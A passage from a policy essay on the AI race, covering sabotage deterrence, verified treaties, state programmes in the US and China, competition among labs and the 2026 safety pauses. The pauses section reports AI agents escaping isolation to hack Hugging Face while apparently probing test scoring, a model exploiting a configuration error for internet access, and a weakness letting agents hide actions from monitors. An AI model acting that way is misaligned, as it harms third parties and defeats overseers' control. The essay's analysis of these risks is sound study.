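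Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. He multiplies these to get about 25%, which he presents as the chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI by at least six months. By his definitions, however, that delay needs only the first two steps, so its chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down, which leaves about a 17% chance that China carries out serious attacks and the United States refuses to yield. These are one analyst's guesses, but on his figures a dangerous confrontation is not much less likely than the United States backing down.

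### Preparing to survive the race

RAND has since proposed a different way to reduce the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for advanced AI whoever builds it first. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy is modelled on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer once their forces could survive a first strike.

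The strategy conflicts with MAIM on an important point, because a resilient AI industry is harder to sabotage. It also addresses the cause of preventive war more directly than MAIM does. In Fearon's terms, better defences raise $p_2$, the declining state's chance of winning later, so that state has less reason to fight now. But if only the leader becomes resilient, the laggard may see a rival that can build superintelligence without fear of interruption. Rideout would calm both sides only if the laggard could also protect itself. It also does little to prevent loss of control, since it does not change the pace of AI development.

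### A verified agreement

States could instead agree not to build superintelligence and check that the others were complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. An inspector who comes to count one kind of weapon may learn where all the others are. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that inspections work best when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and the technology is not integrated into the rest of society.

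AI in general fails both tests, so a treaty covering all of it would probably be hopeless. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence alone has better prospects. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, and no hospital or factory depends on it, because it does not exist yet. Monitors would have to track advanced chips, find every data centre above a certain size and check what its chips were doing. Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and mechanisms built into the chips could help. States could also keep the computers that train new models separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would not need to see military secrets.

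Satellites can easily find large projects, because a site like New Carlisle needs power lines, cooling equipment and enormous buildings. But finding a site does not show what it is for, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Even a model built for sale may bring its developer closer to superintelligence. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on how much computing capacity a state has, but limiting how the state uses that capacity requires access to the chips or the people who run them.

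The monitoring does not have to be perfect. In the example where racing carries a 19% risk of ruin, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance of China secretly completing a superintelligence is below 19%. Even if China were certain to cheat, inspectors would need to catch and stop 81% of secret projects. If a race carried only a 10% risk, they would need to stop 90%. As Katzke and Futerman argue, states that fear the race more can accept weaker monitoring.

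Better algorithms would gradually make this monitoring less effective. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a project that needs a 1,000-megawatt site today would need 37 megawatts after three years and about 4 after five, even without better chips. Inspectors would then have to search many ordinary data centres. A treaty might slow this decline by limiting large experiments, but stopping it would mean policing ideas. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement on large data centres could therefore give safety researchers more years to work, but it probably couldn't last for ever.

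Abecassis would set the limits earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the point where someone gathers enough of them for frontier AI. This would make violations easier to see and leave more time to respond, but also delay useful AI. William MacAskill (2026) has proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, one of several recent calls for international limits that Rendall and colleagues list. As with any other treaty, the questions would be whether states could verify it and whether they would accept the monitoring required.

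States that agreed to a halt would also need some way to deal with one that cheated. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of renewed conflict may be enough to deter cheating, since no rational state would want to restart the race. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and see sabotage as the way to stop them. The two proposals could complement each other. A threat of sabotage is safer if inspectors can show that a violation has occurred, and inspections are more useful if someone can act on what they find.

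The concentration of AI in a few places makes such an agreement easier, because fewer governments need to agree and there are fewer chip suppliers to monitor. Compared with several commercial projects, a single national project would also be easier to monitor, but it would alarm rivals more and be easier to destroy in an attack.

Without an agreement, a leading state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its project, spread it across many sites and finish it quickly. Iraq reacted similarly after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, starting a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. A superintelligence project would be harder to hide while it needed hundreds of megawatts, so rivals could delay it considerably over the next few years. They are more likely to prevent it altogether if states use those years to agree on inspections. If states instead harden and hide their data centres,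 they will find it harder to tell how close others are to superintelligence and will have more reason to hurry.

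## Whether powerful states are in fact building it

A state can rush or hide a superintelligence project only if it has one, and by late 2026 neither the United States nor China had announced a state programme for superintelligence, meaning one that the government runs, or funds and directs. The arguments so far suggest that the most powerful states would have such programmes, because they have the chips, could gain a great deal and fear one another. How surprising it is that neither country has announced one depends partly on how states have treated other dangerous technologies.

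### What drove earlier programmes

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government set up a committee and gave it $6,000, but committed to a full effort only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The Manhattan Project then cost about $2 billion, which few other countries could have afforded in wartime. The United States had the resources to build a bomb, but it started the project because it feared Germany might build one.

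The fear turned out to be exaggerated. In 1942 the German army gave up control of nuclear research because it decided the work would not produce a weapon soon enough. American investigators found out in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, apparently the only scientist to do so for reasons of conscience. The others continued and tested a bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States then used two against Japan. A state can therefore race to build a weapon because it wrongly believes a rival is doing the same, and continue after it learns otherwise.

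The scientists also had to consider whether they might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air, which might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross half the country to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe checked the calculation and found that the air would not burn, because it would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in detail in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They thought a runaway reaction unlikely at any temperature but called for further work.

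Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, wrote that he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if the chance of ending humanity had been above about three in a million. Compton was remembering events from 17 years earlier, and nobody seems to have calculated such a probability, so the threshold may not mean much. Still, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times as high.

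Bethe could settle the question with physics he already knew, but nobody can yet calculate whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. Even nuclear physicists badly underestimated the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They expected it to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

The two superpowers made opposite choices about biological weapons within a few years of each other. In November 1969, after the United States had been developing them for more than 25 years, President Richard Nixon renounced them and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable in battle and added little to nuclear weapons. They also thought further American work might show poor countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. So American strength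 was a reason for restraint, since the United States had another deterrent and a lot to lose if the technology spread.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it was hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, which could have shown them they were wrong.

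Fear may explain part of this, but the Soviet Union also had a nuclear deterrent, so its position among states does not explain why it chose differently. The two governments made decisions very differently. Nixon decided after a review by several agencies, which heard from outside scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson. Congress and the press were also asking questions, partly because thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah. In Moscow, a few officials and scientists could start an enormous programme, and no outsider could object. Two cases can't prove much, but here the concentration of power within each state seems to have mattered more than its concentration among states.

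Weak states have also built dangerous weapons. Pakistan began its nuclear programme in January 1972, weeks after it lost a war with India and more than half its population became citizens of Bangladesh. It tested its first bombs in 1998. Abdul Qadeer Khan brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan from the Netherlands and later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea had lost its Soviet protector and faced much stronger enemies when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later. Both states sought nuclear weapons because they were weak. Germany and Japan are far richer than either country but have never built a nuclear weapon, largely because the United States protects them.

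### How far these cases bear on AI

In these cases, a state's strength affected what it could build and how soon, while insecurity was usually its reason for building. This fits defensive realism better than the view that every state wants as much power as it can get. But these are a few well-known cases, chosen partly because the programmes succeeded or came to light, and AI differs from nuclear and biological weapons in ways that change what to expect.

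The most important difference from the Manhattan Project is that companies are paying for AI development. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money, and the four largest American technology companies expect to spend roughly twenty times that in 2026 alone. In 1942 no company would have paid for an atomic bomb, because the government was the only possible buyer. A government that wants superintelligence today can let companies build it for their customers and step in later. The lack of a Manhattan Project for AI is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the lack of a government bomb project would have been in 1945.

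The American renunciation of biological weapons also gives less reason than it seems to expect powerful states to give up superintelligence. Nixon gave up weapons that would have helped poor countries most. Superintelligence would at first favour whoever had the most chips, so the strongest states have less reason to want a ban. A country as poor as Pakistan was in 1972 could not yet afford enough chips to build superintelligence, however frightened it was. That would change if better algorithms made it possible on ordinary hardware.

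### What the United States funds and orders

The American government's first large response to the prospect of AGI was to hold China back. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip export controls, which began in October 2022, partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. If so, a powerful state acted on the motives described earlier without building anything itself.

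The proposal for a Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, which Katzke and Futerman criticise, came two years later. It was the top recommendation of 32 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), as MeriTalk reported. The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the project's suppliers priority. Companies would have done most of the work, but it would have been a state programme because the government would have funded and directed it. The commission can only advise, and no such programme was publicly known by 2026.

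The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It promised to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres, discourage the states from passing their own AI laws and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer. By that definition, the United States could win by selling chips and software that already exist. The plan mostly supports private firms, although it also recommends research into how to understand and control AI systems.

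The Genesis Mission looks more like a state programme. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform and use it to train AI models and agents for research. He compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department had to name at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and try to show within 270 days that the platform could work on one of them. The order provided no new money and did not make AGI a goal.

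The Genesis Mission is a state programme to use AI for science, not to build superintelligence. It could still bring superintelligence closer, because agents that design and run experiments could also help with AI research. It also gives the government experience in combining public computers and data with private companies' models, experience it would need if it ever ran a larger project.

On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes the accord as voluntary and self-policed. The accord does not fund or order a superintelligence project. It might make the companies somewhat more careful if they keep their promises, but no court can enforce it.

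Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The administration now uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not necessarily mean a project to build superintelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that the force will not function as a research laboratory. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

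The people in charge of the force matter more than its budget. Clayton heads the intelligence agencies and has said that "the risk of not being first is high". The other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, a former managing partner of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has campaigned against AI regulation. They seem more likely to recommend closer cooperation with AI companies than a moratorium. They could also recommend a real state programme, but had not done so when the force began.

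The government spends much less on AI than the companies do. Transformer reports that the Department of Defense asked for $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, less than 1% of the capital spending of the four largest technology companies that year. It has since signed larger contracts, including one with the software company Palantir worth up to $10 billion. These contracts give the military tools and some influence over the companies that make them, but not control over what OpenAI or Google trains next.

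American officials also disagree about what they are racing for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, while Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins. On a podcast from Brookings, an American think tank, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in a clip that China is "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States cannot lose the AI arms race. In most of the models discussed earlier, a leader that far ahead could be careful without losing the race. Officials who cite both the lead and the danger of losing it may not intend to give up any of it for safety.

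### What China says and does

The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and many Americans date the AI race from that plan. The government's later plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the most detailed plan for China's national AI strategy. The initiative mainly addresses economic growth and an ageing population. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so this phrase may not mean a system that matches people at everything.

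Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the most prominent person arguing that China is not racing. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that most of the influential advisers to China's leaders don't expect AGI soon and doubt that current methods will be enough. They see no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The government has instead tried to supply computing power and data to companies of all sizes, and passed a law in April 2025 promising private firms better protection. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state attempt to build AGI by scaling up current methods would require.

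Ó hÉigeartaigh also explains why so many people believe in the race, writing in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote that the story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". An article in Transformer by one of his co-authors gives many examples. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Less than two months later, he and two co-authors proposed deterrence by sabotage as an alternative to racing for dominance.

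This is good evidence that the story has been useful to American companies, but much weaker evidence that it is false. A company can profit from a true warning, and some of the people who gave this one probably believed it. The critics are not neutral either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also paid for some of the research behind the Biden administration's policy. The argument that China isn't racing therefore has to rest on what China does.

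### Evidence that China does want AGI

Some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the eventual aim was superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they are pursuing AGI. These statements show what private companies want, or what they want investors to think. The government could support these companies without adopting their goals.

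Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, think China has adopted at least one of those goals. They argue that China kept its emphasis on the state-sponsored pursuit of AGI while spreading practical AI through its economy. They say it supports several possible routes to AGI, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, links between brains and computers, and "embodied" AI that learns by interacting with the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most promising route, and the researchers say China has begun to try it on the scale of a whole city.

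If CSET is right, the lack of centralised computing power is weaker evidence than Ó hÉigeartaigh's side suggests. A country that expected AGI to come from robots in factories would not need to gather its chips in a few data centres, and its support for practical AI would also count as work towards AGI. But a state that backs several scientific bets is still far from running a crash programme. Many governments fund fusion research without racing to build a reactor before it is safe.

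In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models that makes a different charge. Its investigators found that China gives away open-weight models, with support from state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on them, and that much of China's apparent progress comes from extracting the capabilities of American models. The chairmen compare these models to Huawei equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid billions to remove. This plausibly describes state-backed competition for customers, but it is not evidence of a project to build superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence to bring decisive power would be unlikely to give its best models away.

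*US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (UA.News, 2026) reports an American commission's finding that the Chinese military, which also wants better AI, is trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips despite export controls. An army might use these chips for drones, intelligence or planning, and such AI can be dangerous without being general. The finding therefore shows that China thinks AI matters in war, which hardly anyone in this dispute denies, but it doesn't show that China is building superintelligence.

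China might also have a secret project. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, so a lack of public evidence doesn't rule one out. The lack of evidence means more if such a project would be hard to hide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially puts the chance of a secret Chinese programme at 30%. If outsiders would have missed it 90% of the time, as with laboratories disguised as drug factories, finding nothing should lower the estimate only to about 28%. If they would have missed it only 30% of the time, because it needs huge data centres and scarce chips, the estimate should fall to about 11%. A project that trains ever larger models is closer to the second case, while one that looks for a new method with little computing power is closer to the first.

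Part of the disagreement is about the word "race". China could want AGI and fund research into it without giving up safety for speed. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, contrasts the American fixation on AGI with a broader Chinese effort, and describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. On the available evidence, CSET is probably right that the Chinese state wants AGI eventually, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the state isn't rushing to build it first.

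That could change if China's restraint comes from having too few chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have less of it and less money to spend. If this is the main reason, China's present policy shows how it acts when it is behind and lacks the means to race, and is little guide to what it would do with as many chips as the United States. If its leaders doubt that AGI is near or desirable, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke suggest, they might just use more chips to build more AI for practical uses.

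### Chip sales and talks

The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing to build superintelligence either. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue. A government that was sure the first superintelligence would decide everything would be unlikely to let its only serious rival buy the means to build one. Rendall and colleagues treat this decision and similar ones as signs that Washington is not consistently racing, and note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race.

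The sales are compatible with a race for markets, though. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own chips. Someone who thinks AGI is far off can hold this view and still want to beat China. The Commerce Department has also tightened controls. In November 2026, it issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in third countries such as Malaysia, UA.News reports. Washington now lets China buy some advanced chips but tries to stop it from renting others, which looks more like a compromise between competing interests than a plan to reach superintelligence first.

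After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it "AI".

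The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. The meeting was planned for Shenzhen around the summit of Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. Bessent also said that the two sides should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new restrictions on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

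An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system escaped its makers' control or one side mistook an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and their combined stock of nuclear weapons roughly doubled over the next 23 years. But in the summer of 1963 they also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so communication and restraint can increase together. The AI talks are evidence that both governments see a shared danger and think they can cooperate despite their hostility, but not that either has slowed down.

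### Why governments have done less than the arguments predict

The United States has stronger reasons than any other country to want superintelligence first. It has the most chips, the leading companies and a president who says that winning is everything. If power and rivalry were enough to produce a state programme, the United States should have one, and China, the next most powerful country, should at least be trying to gather its chips in one place.

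Part of the explanation is probably that officials in both capitals doubt superintelligence is possible soon. The theory of decisive strategic advantage gives a government a reason to hurry only if its leaders think it is. The other part, at least in the United States, is that companies are already doing the work. A state programme would give the government more control over the result, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and might slow everything down while officials took charge.

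Both explanations could soon stop applying. The American government spent two years on committees and small grants before it decided to build an atomic bomb, and it changed its mind when scientists it trusted said that a bomb was feasible. An AI system that was obviously taking over AI research, or a credible report that China had started a secret project, might have the same effect. The report would not have to be right, as the German case shows. Leaders who already speak of a race have made such a report easier to believe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

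So far, power has given states the means and some of the motive to build superintelligence early, but it has not led to a state programme to do so. The American government has mostly used its power to help private companies go faster and to limit China's access to chips. For now, how carefully anyone builds superintelligence depends more on those companies than on a government project.

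## Competing firms or a single project

The number of companies close to superintelligence affects their caution in two opposite ways. A company with few rivals can delay releasing a model for three months without losing many customers. But fewer competitors understand its systems well enough to find faults in them, and customers who think it careless can't easily switch to another company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rival has a 10% chance of overtaking a company during a three-month delay, and a 30% chance of finding and publishing a dangerous flaw that the company missed or hid. With one rival, the company has a 90% chance of staying ahead, and the flaw has a 30% chance of being published. With five rivals, those chances are 59% and 83%. Outside checking would help less if rivals had the same flaw in their own models and chose not to disclose it.

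### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, no model has led for as long as 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models up to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead passed from one model to another 17 times, sometimes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days, until March 2025. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies. If that count runs to late 2026, a company has kept its lead for about twelve weeks on average since GPT-4 lost first place.

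It is often unclear who is ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 on one index at its release in June 2026, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide. The index is also of little use for judging unreleased models.

Even so, the twelve-week average gives a rough idea of how likely a company would be to lose its lead during a pause. If a lead had the same chance of ending every week, a company that stopped work for six weeks would still be ahead about 61% of the time, and one that stopped for six months would still be ahead about 11% of the time. These figures overstate the chance of staying ahead, because companies extended some of their leads by releasing better models, which a paused company could not do.

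### A promise that depends on a lead

Anthropic used to describe its safety policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took this to mean that it would stop if it had to, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

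Anthropic now promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the danger is greatest in most of the race models discussed earlier. The July 2026 version still had an appendix on competitors.

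The company's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is plausible, but any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can make it, and most such companies probably do.

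The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

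Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about these constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company would not keep. However, they expect a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release to provoke far less reaction than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. Eleven others had adopted similar policies since Anthropic published its first one in 2023, so companies do copy one another's standards, and they could just as easily copy weaker ones. In the new policy, Anthropic tries to encourage companies to copy better standards. It promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could match it for about what the competitor spent or less.

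The policy sets only a minimum. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed it four days earlier.

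OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (18 August 2026). It stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October.

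Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that the company wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller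 research projects continued, so the delay would set back progress by less than six weeks.

### What might explain the pauses

Security failures fit the timing of the pauses best, since they preceded both of OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pause. A lead over competitors explains less. If only a clear leader could risk pausing, we would not expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have both paused in the same summer, soon after their best models had scored almost the same. But the pauses were short and partial. Companies may be able to pause for a few weeks in almost any competitive position, and need a real lead only to pause for longer.

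No new law forced the companies to stop. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the United States passed no new AI laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight in September. Older laws may have had some influence, since a company risks lawsuits if its agents break into other people's computers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

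Employees may have mattered more than the general public. Ya Libnan reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Because such researchers are scarce, one who disagrees with a company can put pressure on it by threatening to join another. In this respect competition encourages caution, because a researcher in the only project would have no other project to join.

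Investors could make a delay easier or harder. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before its November announcement, so it could easily afford a delay, but its new shareholders might have wanted faster growth.

These cases show that companies can pause even when competition is close. They can't show how likely a pause is, because outsiders don't know how often a company noticed something dangerous and carried on. They also can't show whether incidents, worried employees or talk of regulation led to the pauses, because all three were present in the same few months.

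The nearest example of a company with a long lead is OpenAI in 2023. It spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and a month after the release Sam Altman said that the company was not yet training GPT-5. This fits the theory that a lead lets a company take its time. But OpenAI may have held off on GPT-5 because it needed more chips or new ideas, and it could not have known that its lead would last a year.

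Victims and independent reviewers can expose problems without help from a competing AI company. A victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In October, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. A monopoly could also invite such reviewers, or the law could require it to. Competitors would still help, because they have the expertise to find problems and a commercial reason to publish them.

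### Slowing down together

Competitors could avoid the disadvantage of pausing alone by agreeing to slow down together. In July, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day.

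ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's best model was then well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, so this is another sign that a company can delay a release without being in the lead. But delaying one release because of a problem does not commit a company to the same pace as its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down have a reason to break the agreement if a rich competitor is not part of it.

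Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that a joint slowdown breaks antitrust law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and written that the government should mediate talks about a joint slowdown, or at least enable them.

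The lawsuit points to a difficulty with relying on a few firms. Four companies can agree on a slowdown much more easily than forty, but they can also more easily agree to raise prices or accept the same weak safety standard. An outsider who saw only that all four had slowed their model releases could not tell which kind of agreement they had made.

By 30 November, Amodei was asking for a law that would bind everyone. His proposals included risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. If a new generation now takes six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen that cycle by up to half. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit.

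David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out small ones. Audit costs are largely fixed, so a rule that cost $100 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $100 million. Exempting small companies would answer much of this objection. But open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so the exemption would have to depend on a model's capabilities as well as its maker's size.

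### Merging the Western projects

A government could instead end competition among Western companies by merging their AI projects into one (centralising them). In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what this would change. They call their conclusions uncertain and present the essay as a rough research note.

A merger would remove the pressure to beat other Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside one project can still race each other and a government could regulate the companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety if companies test one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers by being safer. The last of these works only if customers can tell which systems are safer, and they probably can't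 when the danger is a model that behaves well until someone gives it more power.

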